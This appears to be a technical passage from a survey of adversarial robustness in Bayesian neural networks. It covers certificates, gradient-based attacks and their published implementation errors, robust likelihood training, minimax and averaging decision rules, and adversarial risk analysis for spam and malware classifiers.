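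In one simulation, 10 of 100 quadrotor flights crashed with clustered smoothing, compared with 41 with ordinary trimmed smoothing and 36 without smoothing. In a traffic test, 2.5% of decisions were risky with clustered smoothing, compared with 16.5% with trimmed smoothing and 7.5% with plain averaging. The theory covers Bayesian neural networks, but both tests used other kinds of random predictors.

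The clustered output is not the Bayes decision under squared loss. If the two steering angles are −1 and 1, the mean has an expected squared loss of 1, while picking one at random has an expected loss of 2. The random choice is better on the road because it avoids a collision that squared loss does not count. The theorem also requires the same division into clusters for every input in the ball. A deployed system receives only the altered input, so it cannot rebuild the clusters around each new input and keep the guarantee.

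### What a confidence level means

A confidence of 99.9% means the procedure issues a false certificate in at most 0.1% of runs. This probability comes from the random samples, not from the attacker. A true smoothing certificate covers every input in the ball, including one the attacker chooses after seeing the certificate, but if the certificate is false, the attacker may succeed every time.

A sound bound, such as one from bound propagation, is never wrong, so a user can compute it for any number of inputs and keep the best of several attempts. Statistical certificates can be wrong, so they need a correction in both cases. Certifying 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence each produces up to ten false certificates on average. For 95% confidence that all 10,000 are correct, each needs an error probability of 0.000005, which takes about 1.8 times as many samples for the same precision. If a user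 repeats a test at 95% confidence until it passes, up to 20 times, the probability of a false certificate can be as high as 64%.

Some newer methods limit errors only on average over inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) trains a substitute that takes less computation than the certificate it replaces, and controls how often the substitute wrongly approves an input drawn from the data. With a false-approval rate of 1% over all inputs, the substitute could still wrongly approve every input in a particular 1% of them.

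## Searching for an input that changes the decision

An attack searches T for an input at which the Bayes decision falls outside the safe set S. One such input proves that the decision is not robust, however it was found. A failed search does not prove robustness, because it may have missed such an input. The share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share with correct, robust decisions, and the certified share is a lower limit.

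Sampling error alone can flip a BNN's decision near a tie, so a tester should confirm each flip with a large, fresh sample of networks.

### Following the gradient of the averaged prediction

Most attacks use the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true class, −log p. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back into T whenever it leaves.

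Under 0-1 loss, a BNN's decision depends on the average of its networks' probabilities, so an attack should raise the loss of that average. Some researchers have instead raised the average of the networks' losses. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Bayes* that this attack is weaker when the loss is convex. If p is the probability a network gives the correct class, −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Networks that are already wrong therefore dominate the average loss, but making them more wrong hardly changes the averaged prediction.

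Suppose that an attacker can choose between two changes to an input, and that three equally probable networks give the true class these probabilities:

| Input | Network A | Networks B and C | Average probability | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| First change | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| Second change | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

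The input change that gives the highest average loss leaves the decision correct when there are two classes, but the change that gives the highest loss for the average prediction flips it.

Attacking one sampled network can fail in a similar way. In the earlier example with three networks and three points, attacking only network A would lead to point 1, where A is wrong but the average is still 0.63.

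Using too few networks also makes the direction unreliable. Suppose that for one pixel the networks' gradients follow a Gaussian whose mean is a tenth of its standard deviation. One network then gives the right sign with probability 54%, an average over 100 networks with probability 84%, and an average over 1,000 with probability 99.9%. The closer the gradients come to cancelling, the more networks the attack needs. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* that averaging over many samples has worked against BNNs but takes a lot of computation. The extra computation matters less to an attacker, who needs only one bad input, than to a developer who has to test several models.

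### Why the gradients may cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the averaged gradient is zero in an idealised limit, so gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. They assumed infinitely wide networks, unlimited training data, training that reaches zero loss, and exact inference with an uninformative prior. They also assumed that the data lie on a smooth surface, called the data manifold. In the interesting case, this surface has fewer dimensions than the input space, which is plausible for images because most combinations of pixel values look like static.

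In this limit every network in the posterior gives the right output everywhere on the manifold. Moving along the manifold therefore does not raise the loss, and any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to it. The data do not constrain how the output changes in perpendicular directions. For every network whose output slopes upwards in such a direction, another network gives the same outputs on the manifold and slopes downwards by the same amount. Both fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they get the same posterior weight and their slopes cancel.

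However, even if every network has an opposite, the two kinds may not have equal total probability. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025), the extended journal version, describes the 2020 cancellation as a conjecture and proves it when the manifold is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The new theorem holds for any amount of training data.

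The proof treats the infinitely wide BNN as a Gaussian process, whose posterior mean is μ̄(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Suppose that the kernel depends only on the dot product of its inputs, k(x, xᵢ) = g(x·xᵢ). Its slope in a direction v is

g′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ).

If v is perpendicular to the subspace and xᵢ lies in it, then v·xᵢ = 0, so every term in the sum is flat in the direction v, and the mean is too.

Individual functions generally still slope perpendicular to the subspace, so the slope has nonzero variance, but it averages to zero because the posterior is symmetric. Reflecting the input space through the subspace leaves the training inputs in place and changes no kernel value. A function and its mirror image are therefore equally probable, and their perpendicular slopes are opposite. By the same symmetry, the averaged softmax probability, which determines the class, also has zero perpendicular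 slope.

### What a zero gradient leaves open

The prediction can change within T even if its gradient is zero at one input. Suppose a GP has a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 1 and its training inputs all lie on a line. At a distance δ from the line, the posterior mean is exp(−δ²/2) times its value at the nearest point on the line. The slope away from the line is zero at the line itself, but a prediction of 1 there falls to 0.9 at δ = 0.46 and to 0.61 at δ = 1. If S runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the decision is not robust in any neighbourhood that extends more than 0.46 from the line. An attack that starts slightly off the line can follow the gradient, which is nonzero there.

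This example is more favourable when there are two classes with equal costs, because the factor exp(−δ²/2) never changes the sign of the mean. A perpendicular change therefore cannot flip the class, although a change along the line still can.

Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on limited data can have slopes along the manifold, and that the cancellation is only approximate when the manifold is curved. Real networks have finite width, and variational inference need not preserve the symmetry of the exact posterior. Carbone and colleagues say that nobody has a rigorous test of how close a real network is to the limit. A very small gradient gives little protection against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses only the gradient's sign. The theorem also does not cover attacks that search without gradients.

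### The experiments behind the theorem

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the cancellation on a regression problem whose data lay on a line in two dimensions. As they widened the BNN's hidden layer, the average slope perpendicular to the line shrank, while the slope along the line stayed about the same. Ordinary networks had larger perpendicular slopes, which also shrank with width, but more slowly.

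For images, Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. With one sampled network the gradients were clearly non-zero, but with 100 they were close to zero, and they fell faster for HMC than for VI. The group then attacked 500 images at ε = 0.1, using 250 sampled networks. As a control, they moved each pixel up or down by ε at random. The table gives accuracy after each change:

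| Data and inference | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They took the weakness of the gradient attacks as support for the theorem, but an attack that does worse than random signs can also indicate faulty gradients. The random changes already show that at most 85.0% of the MNIST decisions under HMC were correct and robust, not 97.0%.

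The journal version used stronger attacks, which averaged gradients over 50 sampled networks, on networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The results below come from its preprint, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), and use ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion MNIST. The Carlini–Wagner attack is another gradient-based method.

| Data and training | Original accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
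|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion MNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

The BNNs did better than the ordinary networks, but VI scored 50.8% on MNIST under PGD, compared with 93.8% for a different network in 2020. HMC had an advantage, but it lost seven points in original accuracy on MNIST.

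The group also compared more than 1,000 networks with different settings. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones were also more robust to FGSM. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones were less robust, and VI networks showed a weaker form of this trend. The group used a different ε for each training method, so the robustness scores can't be compared between methods.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested ZOO, an attack that does not need the model's gradients. It queries the model at nearby inputs and estimates the gradient from the differences in output. ZOO was much less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks, and least effective on those trained with HMC. This is limited evidence about gradient-free attacks in general, because ZOO still works only if the averaged prediction changes measurably over a small step. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*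 (Yuan, 2020) adapts a wider range of methods to BNNs, including genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate candidate inputs, and surrogate models, which imitate the target.

### The errors found by *Attacking Bayes*

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found two errors in the attacks of Carbone and colleagues. First, the attacks averaged the networks' loss gradients instead of taking the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Second, many networks had logits so large that rounding made their gradients exactly zero, so these networks contributed nothing to the attack.

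The second error was applying the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes logits and converts them to probabilities, but a BNN already outputs probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a true-class probability of 1 into 0.23. If a wrong class has probability 1, the true class gets 0.085 instead of 0. The loss therefore ranges only from 1.46 to 2.46, and its gradient is a poor guide for the attack's search.

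They corrected the softmax and divided the logits by 100 while searching, then tested the resulting inputs on the original model. PGD with 40 steps reduced MNIST accuracy to 2.2% for HMC and 0.1% for VI. The accuracies reported in 2020 were 97.0% and 93.8%, but those attacks used ε = 0.1 instead of 0.3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the larger radius.

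Other corrections in *Attacking Bayes* kept the radius fixed. Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty for BNNs in 2021, but their code attacked one randomly chosen network and used a step size of 10,000 for PGD. At ε = 0.16, fixing the attack reduced accuracy from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and averaged gradients in the code for Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues' robust likelihood. They report that HMC accuracy on Fashion MNIST at ε = 0.1 was 40% with these errors and about 6% under a correct attack.

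They then trained their own BNNs using HMC, dropout, VI with independent Gaussians, and function-space VI, which compares distributions over functions instead of weights. Each PGD attack took 40 steps with 10 sampled networks per step, and they measured accuracy with 100 networks. MNIST and Fashion MNIST used a four-layer convolutional network, and CIFAR-10 used the larger ResNet-18. Accuracy under PGD was:

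| Inference | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| VI | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space VI | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

Accuracy on the original inputs was above 99% on MNIST and between 92% and 95% on the other datasets. The BNNs were therefore no more robust than ordinary networks at these radii.

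These radii are standard in the field partly because every ordinary model fails at them, so a modest Bayesian advantage cannot show up. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller radii and found no marked advantage, although the results varied considerably with random seeds and training settings. Their findings do not settle whether the 2025 HMC results hold, because those come from different networks.

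*Attacking Bayes* disputes the experiments but states that it does not dispute the theorem. Its HMC networks had only about 100,000 parameters, and one run kept 100 samples after discarding 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples. Such a short chain may not represent the exact posterior well. Still, the results show that averaging alone does not make the BNNs people can train in practice robust.

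The journal version appeared online in April 2024, the same month as the *Attacking Bayes* preprint, and does not respond to it. The journal version still defines its attack through averaged loss gradients, so a better attack might lower the accuracy it reports. A later paper, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, accepts the criticism and cites *Attacking Bayes* as evidence that Bayesian methods are not inherently robust.

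### Attacks on expected utility

Attacking the most probable class is appropriate only under 0-1 loss. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* gives a more general attack that moves the average of any function g(x, y) under the posterior predictive distribution towards a chosen target. If g is the outcome y, this average is the predictive mean. g can also be a utility.

To change a Bayes decision from a to b, an attacker can set g = L(a, y) − L(b, y) and raise its average above zero. In the earlier illness example, a missed illness has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If p is the probability of illness, the average for changing "well" to "ill" is 11p − 1, so the attacker only has to raise p from 0.05 to above 1/11 (about 0.09). An attack that counts as successful only when p passes one half could miss this change.

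The attack minimises the squared distance between the average of g and its target. The gradient of this distance is a product of two averages, one for the current error and one for the direction of change. Using the same samples for both would bias the product, so the algorithm draws a separate set for each.

In the paper's wine example, a winery reports slightly false measurements to raise the expected market value of a bottle, which grows as exp(y²/100) with the quality score y. The example uses a BNN with three hidden neurons and a variant of HMC. Changing the measurements by a Euclidean length of 0.5 raised the expected value from about 1.4 to 3. A value of 3 corresponds to a quality above 10, but the paper gives the scale as 3 to 8, so a simple check on the prediction's range would catch this attack.

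Attackers who did not know the network's architecture did almost as well. At the same radius, the typical distance from the target was 0.73 with only a third of the training data, 0.43 with the seven most informative of the 11 measurements, and 1.36 with the seven least informative. The paper calls this last result reasonably effective, but the starting distance was only about 1.6.

In one of its simpler tests, the paper reports that an input change of length 0.2 moved a linear model's prediction from −0.5 to 1.9. The model's coefficients were about −1 and 2, so a change of that length can move the prediction by at most 0.2 × √5 ≈ 0.45. The printed radius of 0.2 seems to be about five times too small, and the paper's other regression radii may have the same problem.

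### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

An attacker may also want to move the whole predictive distribution, for example to make a prediction higher and less certain. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* does this by minimising the KL divergence from a target distribution to the model's. The gradient contains a ratio of two averages over networks, and replacing each with a sample average biases the ratio. The algorithm removes this bias by combining estimates from randomly chosen sample sizes.

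If this attack brings the distribution close enough to the target, the decision will usually match the target's decision under any bounded loss, except near a tie. However, the attack imposes more conditions than are needed to flip a single decision.

In a second wine test, the target had twice the original mean and four times the variance. An attack with radius 0.7 raised the probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9. Variance was harder to control in linear regression. With plenty of data, most of the predictive variance was noise that did not depend on the input, so the attacker could not change it. With only ten training points, moving the input away from the data increased the variance.

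### Attacks on uncertainty

If a model can decline uncertain cases, an attack can make it accept a case it should decline, or decline one it could handle, without changing the most probable class.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tested both on a small BNN trained with VI on MNIST. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. On unaltered images, entropy was low for digits and higher for letters from the notMNIST dataset. Altering each image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters until the two groups were almost indistinguishable. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it.

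Feng and colleagues tested whether uncertainty can reveal an attack. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones in steps of 1%, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across the steps. Random rejection scores 50%. Their two-stage attack first changed the class and then lowered the uncertainty. On MNIST, the scores were 60% for HMC, 27% for dropout, 20% for VI and 18% for function-space VI. On Fashion MNIST, even HMC scored only 41%. Attacks aimed only at changing the class often brought the score below 50%, because they produced wrong predictions that were more confident than the correct ones.

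They also attacked images from outside the training classes. For a CIFAR-10 model that also received photographs of house numbers, lowering the model's uncertainty about the house numbers reduced the score from about 80% to 15%. This is about the lowest possible score, so the attack made the system reject nearly all the real CIFAR-10 images before any house numbers. The paper gives the minimum as 12.5% because it assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line as the system rejects more images, but accuracy actually follows a curve.

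Feng and colleagues also examined an earlier claim by Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal (2018) that dropout uncertainty could detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. They found that the code clipped the noisy control images to almost pure black and white, let the network use statistics that differed between the groups of images, and applied softmax twice. Once these errors were corrected, detection was no better than chance.

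### The gap between attacks and certificates

Berrada and colleagues applied both attacks and guaranteed bounds to the same dropout networks. In their test of separating familiar from unfamiliar images, the results of the two methods differed by 31 to 41 percentage points, and the true values could be anywhere between them.

Published attacks and certificates for decisions mostly concern different networks and radii. For a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained with VI, Berrada and colleagues certified 74.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.025, with truncated weights. The PGD attack of Bortolussi and colleagues on a similar network left at most 50.8% of images robust at ε = 0.1. These results are compatible, but the robust share remains uncertain between the two radii, which differ by a factor of four.

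The gap between certified radii and successful attack radii is wider for other networks. On MNIST, BNN-DP certified an average radius of 0.015 for a network with 64 hidden neurons, while attacks by Feng and colleagues succeeded against nearly every decision at a radius 20 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the best average certified radii were between 0.00009 and 0.00019, while the attacks used a radius of 8/255, which is 165 to 350 times as large. Part of this gap comes from loose bounds and part from the choice of attack radius, since a much smaller change might also have succeeded. Measuring the gap properly would require finding the smallest successful attack and the largest certified radius for each image on the same network.

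## Training for stable decisions and choosing one prediction for a whole neighbourhood

Ordinary training scores each network only at the training inputs, so it does not keep the Bayes decision stable at nearby inputs. A developer can change the likelihood so that the posterior gives more probability to stable networks, or leave the posterior unchanged and choose one prediction that suits the whole neighbourhood of the observed input.

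### The robust likelihood

Wicker and colleagues changed the likelihood in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*. For a training input x with observed class y, the ordinary likelihood is s_y(x, w), the probability that the network with weights w gives to class y. The robust likelihood combines this with the lowest probability that the same network gives to class y within a distance η:

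λ s_y(x, w) + (1 − λ) min s_y(x′, w), where the minimum is over all x′ within η of x.

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary likelihood, and λ = 0 uses only the worst case. The main experiments used λ = 0.25. In the general version, the radius is random, and the formula averages the worst cases over the radius's distribution.

Suppose that two networks give the observed class these probabilities:

| Network | At the training input | At the worst input nearby | Robust likelihood |
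|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With equal prior probabilities and ten training examples like this one, network A has a posterior probability of 85% under the ordinary likelihood and 0.02% under the robust likelihood.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so Wicker and colleagues replace it with a lower bound from interval bound propagation (IBP). Each training step uses a network with fixed weights, so only the inputs need ranges. Because the bound is differentiable, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can use it with few changes. They also tried estimating the minimum with a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which gives no guarantee.

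The robust likelihood is stricter than decision robustness requires, because it tests each network separately. In the earlier three-point example, it would penalise all three networks even though their average was correct at every point.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

To certify the trained model, Wicker and colleagues fix a list of sampled networks and average their IBP bounds. They then apply the earlier test, which compares the lowest probability of the true class with the highest probability of each other class. The certificate covers only those sampled networks, not the full posterior.

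The best certified accuracy was 75% on MNIST and 73% on Fashion MNIST at ε = 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255. The MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 512 neurons. On MNIST, the same method certified no images for networks trained with the ordinary likelihood or with PGD.

These networks may still have had stable decisions despite a certified accuracy of zero, because IBP gives loose bounds on most networks. Its bounds are much tighter on networks trained to keep them narrow. When Wicker and colleagues used linear bounds to measure the largest certified radius, training with IBP roughly doubled it, which is a fairer measure of the improvement than the rise from 0% to 75%.

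They also report that about 80% of MNIST images withstood PGD after training with PGD. This figure is less reliable because Feng and colleagues found errors in the attack code. The certified figures do not depend on an attack.

On MNIST, accuracy on unaltered images was similar to accuracy after ordinary training. Accuracy can fall much more on other data, as it did for the two-class traffic-sign network described earlier, which dropped from 98% to 72%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only about 60%, although the networks were small.

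The choice of λ strongly affects some inference methods. For one form of VI, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy on MNIST by about 50 percentage points. Training with a radius η smaller than the test radius weakened the certificates, while a much larger η could interfere with learning. Replacing the fixed radius with one drawn at random from a Rayleigh or exponential distribution also weakened the certificates.

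Training with the robust likelihood also changed the networks' confidence on images unlike their training data. MNIST networks became less certain about pictures of clothing while staying confident about digits. With ordinary training, CIFAR-10 networks were more confident about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. Robust training reversed this for two of the three inference methods, but it also made the networks less certain about CIFAR-10 images.

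### Whether the result is still a posterior

The robust likelihood can sum to less than one across classes, because each class has its own worst input. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a well-defined probability.

Suppose a network gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 at the training input and between 0.4 and 0.9 nearby. The lowest probability for class 2 is then 0.1. With λ = 0.25, the robust likelihood is 0.5 for class 1 and 0.125 for class 2, a total of 0.625. Rescaling them to add up to one would give class 1 a likelihood of 0.8 again, which removes the penalty for instability.

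The formula becomes a proper likelihood if we add a third outcome, such as "no label", that takes the missing 0.375 and never occurs in the training data. However, Wicker and colleagues predict with the ordinary softmax probabilities, so they use one probability model for training and another for prediction. The result is better described as a generalised posterior, meaning a prior multiplied by a score other than the likelihood and then rescaled. It is still a valid distribution over weights, so the definition of the Bayes decision and the methods for certifying it apply unchanged. But its probabilities reflect a preference for stability as well as the evidence in the data.

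Ye and Zhu's Bayesian adversarial learning (2018) alternates between sampling weights that lower the loss on altered data and sampling altered data that raise the loss for the current weights. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that no joint distribution has both sampling distributions as its conditionals, because the first requires the joint probability to fall as the loss rises and the second requires it to rise. The sampler therefore has no valid posterior to converge to, although the networks it produces may still be useful.

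### Two rules for choosing one prediction

Suppose that a system observes x′ and that T now contains every input that could have been the true one. If the perturbation is at most ε, T is the ball of radius ε around x′. The minimax prediction has the smallest worst-case expected loss:

choose a to minimise max over x in T of ρ(a, x).

The averaging prediction uses a distribution p(x | x′) over the true input given the observed one:

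choose a to minimise ∫ ρ(a, x) p(x | x′) dx.

This formula assumes that once the true input x is known, the observed input x′ gives no further information about the outcome.

In the earlier illness example, the two possible records have illness probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30, and a missed illness costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Suppose that the first record is the true one with probability 0.9:

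| Prediction | Loss at 0.05 | Loss at 0.30 | Highest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Ill | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.925 |

The minimax prediction is "ill" and the averaging prediction is "well". Averaging would also give "ill" if the second record had a probability above about 0.16.

The rules can disagree only if the best prediction changes within T. Suppose a* is optimal at every input in T, so that ρ(a*, x) ≤ ρ(a, x) for every other prediction a and every x in T. Averaging both sides over any distribution on T preserves the inequality, so a* has the lowest average loss. The inequality also implies that the highest loss of a* is no more than that of a. Both rules therefore choose a*. If a* is strictly better at every input and its highest loss occurs at some input in T, no other prediction ties with it under the minimax rule, because every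 other prediction has a higher loss at that input.

If a certificate shows that the Bayes decision is the same throughout the ball around x′, the choice between the rules therefore doesn't matter. Certifying only that the decision stays within a safe set S of several acceptable outputs is not enough, because the best prediction may still vary within S.

In regression, the best prediction usually varies at least slightly from input to input. Under squared loss, the averaging prediction is the weighted average of the predictive means. If the predictive variance is constant over T, the minimax prediction is the midpoint between the lowest and highest means. For two inputs with equal variances, means of 10 and 14, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging gives 10.4 and minimax gives 12. If the variances are 1 and 9 instead, the minimax prediction moves to 13, because the larger variance raises the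 expected loss at the second input.

With two classes, the minimax prediction depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities of one class in T, and the methods for guaranteed bounds can enclose both. In the illness example, the highest expected loss of predicting "well" is 10 times the highest illness probability, and that of predicting "ill" is 1 minus the lowest illness probability. Loose bounds may change which prediction is chosen, but they still give a valid upper limit on the chosen prediction's worst-case expected loss.

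Neither rule makes the deployed prediction constant, because T moves with x′ and the chosen prediction can change as a result. The minimax rule guarantees a limit on the expected loss, whichever input in T is the true one.

### When minimax is too cautious

The minimax rule does not take into account how likely each input is. Suppose that the illness probability is 0.001 for one possible record and 0.1 for another. The highest expected losses are 1.0 for "well" and 0.999 for "ill", so the minimax prediction is "ill". If the first record is the true one in 99 cases out of 100, the average loss is 0.02 for "well" and 0.998 for "ill". The minimax prediction therefore has about fifty times the average loss, while its worst-case loss is only 0.001 lower.

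Averaging has the opposite weakness, since it relies on weights that may be wrong. In the table above, a 10% weight on the riskier record leads to the prediction "well". If an attacker makes risky records look like the observed one, the riskier record could be the true one every time, and the expected loss would then be 3.00 instead of 0.75. Averaging is reasonable when the changes come from a measurable source, such as sensor noise. Minimax is easier to defend when an attacker knows the model and can adapt, or when a single large loss would be unacceptable.

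The two rules are closely related. The illness decision is hardest when the riskier record has a weight of 0.164, where both predictions have the same average loss of 0.909. A system that randomly predicts "well" 9% of the time and "ill" otherwise has this same expected loss at both records, slightly below the 0.95 for always predicting "ill". This works only if the attacker cannot foresee the random choice.

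### Choosing the best worst-case utility

Harikumar and colleagues apply the minimax idea to decisions such as choosing a treatment. They divide the inputs into variables that stay fixed and variables that may change by up to ε, such as a cholesterol reading. If U_d(x) is the utility of decision d, they define its robust value as the lowest utility within that range:

V_d(ε) = min U_d(x′) over the permitted x′.

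The robust decision is the one with the highest V_d. This highest value cannot rise as ε grows. A larger neighbourhood contains every input in a smaller one, so the minimum for each decision stays the same or falls.

They do not know the utility function exactly, so they find the robust decision for each function in the posterior and then compute the probability that each decision is the best. The minimax prediction instead comes from averaging the utility over the posterior first and then taking the worst input in T. Suppose that two functions are equally probable and T has two inputs. Treatment A has utilities of 10 and 0 at the two inputs under one function, and 0 and 10 under the other. Treatment B always has a utility of 4. Treatment A's worst utility is 0 under each function, so B is the robust decision with probability 1. But A's average utility is 5 at both inputs, so the minimax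 prediction is A.

Harikumar and colleagues use these probabilities to decide which data to collect. Their criterion selects the observation that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the robust decision the most. They compared it with five other criteria, including one that targets the best decision without perturbation.

In a one-dimensional test with three decisions, the robust criterion gave better average and worst-case outcomes than the alternatives when ε was 0.3 or 0.5. The non-robust criterion was more accurate on unperturbed inputs. The test favoured the robust approach because one decision had a smooth outcome function, while a small change in the input could greatly alter the outcomes of the other two. In a second test, with five input variables and four decisions, the robust criterion again found the robust decision more often than the alternatives, whether one or three of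 the variables could change.

Harikumar and colleagues also used data from osteoarthritis patients to choose when to schedule the next follow-up. At ε = 0.7, the robust criterion matched or exceeded the others on average and in the worst cases. At ε = 20 it performed worse, which they attribute to excessive pessimism. In the one-dimensional test, too, the best ε for choosing data depended on the size of the changes at test time. A user who cannot estimate that size could easily choose an ε that makes the decisions worse.

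### Modelling the attacker

Adversarial risk analysis replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over what an opponent will do, and the defender then maximises expected utility, as *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) object that game-theoretic defences usually assume each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, although fraudsters and spammers try to hide theirs. In one of the paper's examples, adding a single word common in legitimate emails raised the share of spam that a standard filter missed from 19% to 50%.

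The 2021 thesis *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* distinguishes two probabilities a classifier could use. An ordinary classifier uses p(y | X = x′), which treats the observed input x′ as the original. A classifier that allows for an attacker uses p(y | X′ = x′), the probability of class y given that it received x′.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, compute the second probability by adding up all the ways in which x′ could have arisen. They assume that attackers alter only malicious items. Suppose that half of all emails are spam and that, before any attack, two kinds of email have these probabilities:

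| Email | Among spam | Among legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|
| Without the common word | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| With the common word | 0.01 | 0.04 |

An ordinary classifier gives the email with the word a spam probability of 0.01/0.05 = 0.20. If spammers add the word to 60% of the spam that lacks it, the probability that an email is spam and contains the word rises from 0.01 to 0.07. The spam probability for an email with the word is then 0.07/0.11, or about 0.64.

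To estimate how often spammers make each change, the defender assigns distributions to the attacker's utilities and beliefs, draws from them many times, and finds the best attack for each draw. The attacker's beliefs include a guess about how the defender will respond, which depends on what the defender expects the attacker to do. This reasoning could continue indefinitely, so Naveiro and colleagues stop when no more information is available and use a vague distribution at that point.

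Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extend the method to many classes and any probabilistic classifier. They use the averaging prediction, sampling possible originals from p(x | x′) and averaging their class probabilities. To get the samples, they draw inputs, simulate the attack on each, and keep those for which the result is close enough to x′.

This rule loses information when the attack depends on the class. In the email example, the original lacked the word with probability 0.55. Averaging the spam probabilities of the two possible originals, 0.67 without the word and 0.20 with it, gives 0.45, so the classifier accepts the email. But only spammers add the word, so an altered email is certainly spam, and the correct spam probability is 0.64. The paper's sampling algorithm already draws a class for each possible original, so it could avoid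 the error by keeping those classes.

Gallego and colleagues tested the rule on programs described by 76 yes-or-no features, where the attacker could change one feature of each malicious program. Accuracy was 68% without attacks and 52% with them. Modelling the attacker raised accuracy under attack to 66%. Giving equal weight to every input that differs from x′ in one feature left it at 52%.

The comparison shows how much the weights matter, but it favours the attacker model. The defender's distributions were centred on the attacker's true utilities and probabilities, which a real defender would not know. The equal-weight rule also assumed that every program had been changed, although half were harmless and unaltered.

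### The attacker as a random channel

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* covers training and prediction. It models the attacker as a random channel, p(x′ | x, w), that turns a clean input x into an altered input x′ and may depend on the network's weights w.

The reactive defence leaves training unchanged and averages predictions over the possible clean inputs. In its simplest form, it uses the training inputs as candidates and weights each by the probability that the channel would turn it into x′. One version weights all the sampled networks equally, while another gives more weight to networks under which the observed x′ is more probable. Both versions need the training data for every prediction.

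The proactive defence changes the likelihood by averaging over the channel during training:

p(y | x, w) = ∫ p(y | x′, w) p(x′ | x, w) dx′.

Unlike the robust likelihood, these values always sum to one across the classes, because every class uses the same distribution of altered inputs. After training, the model predicts in the usual way. The paper proves with a linear Gaussian example that the two defences generally give different predictive distributions. In that example, only the reactive defence's variance includes a constant term for uncertainty about the clean input.

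The version of randomised smoothing that averages class probabilities instead of counting votes is a special case of the reactive defence. It uses only the most probable parameters, assumes a flat prior over clean inputs and has a channel that adds Gaussian noise.

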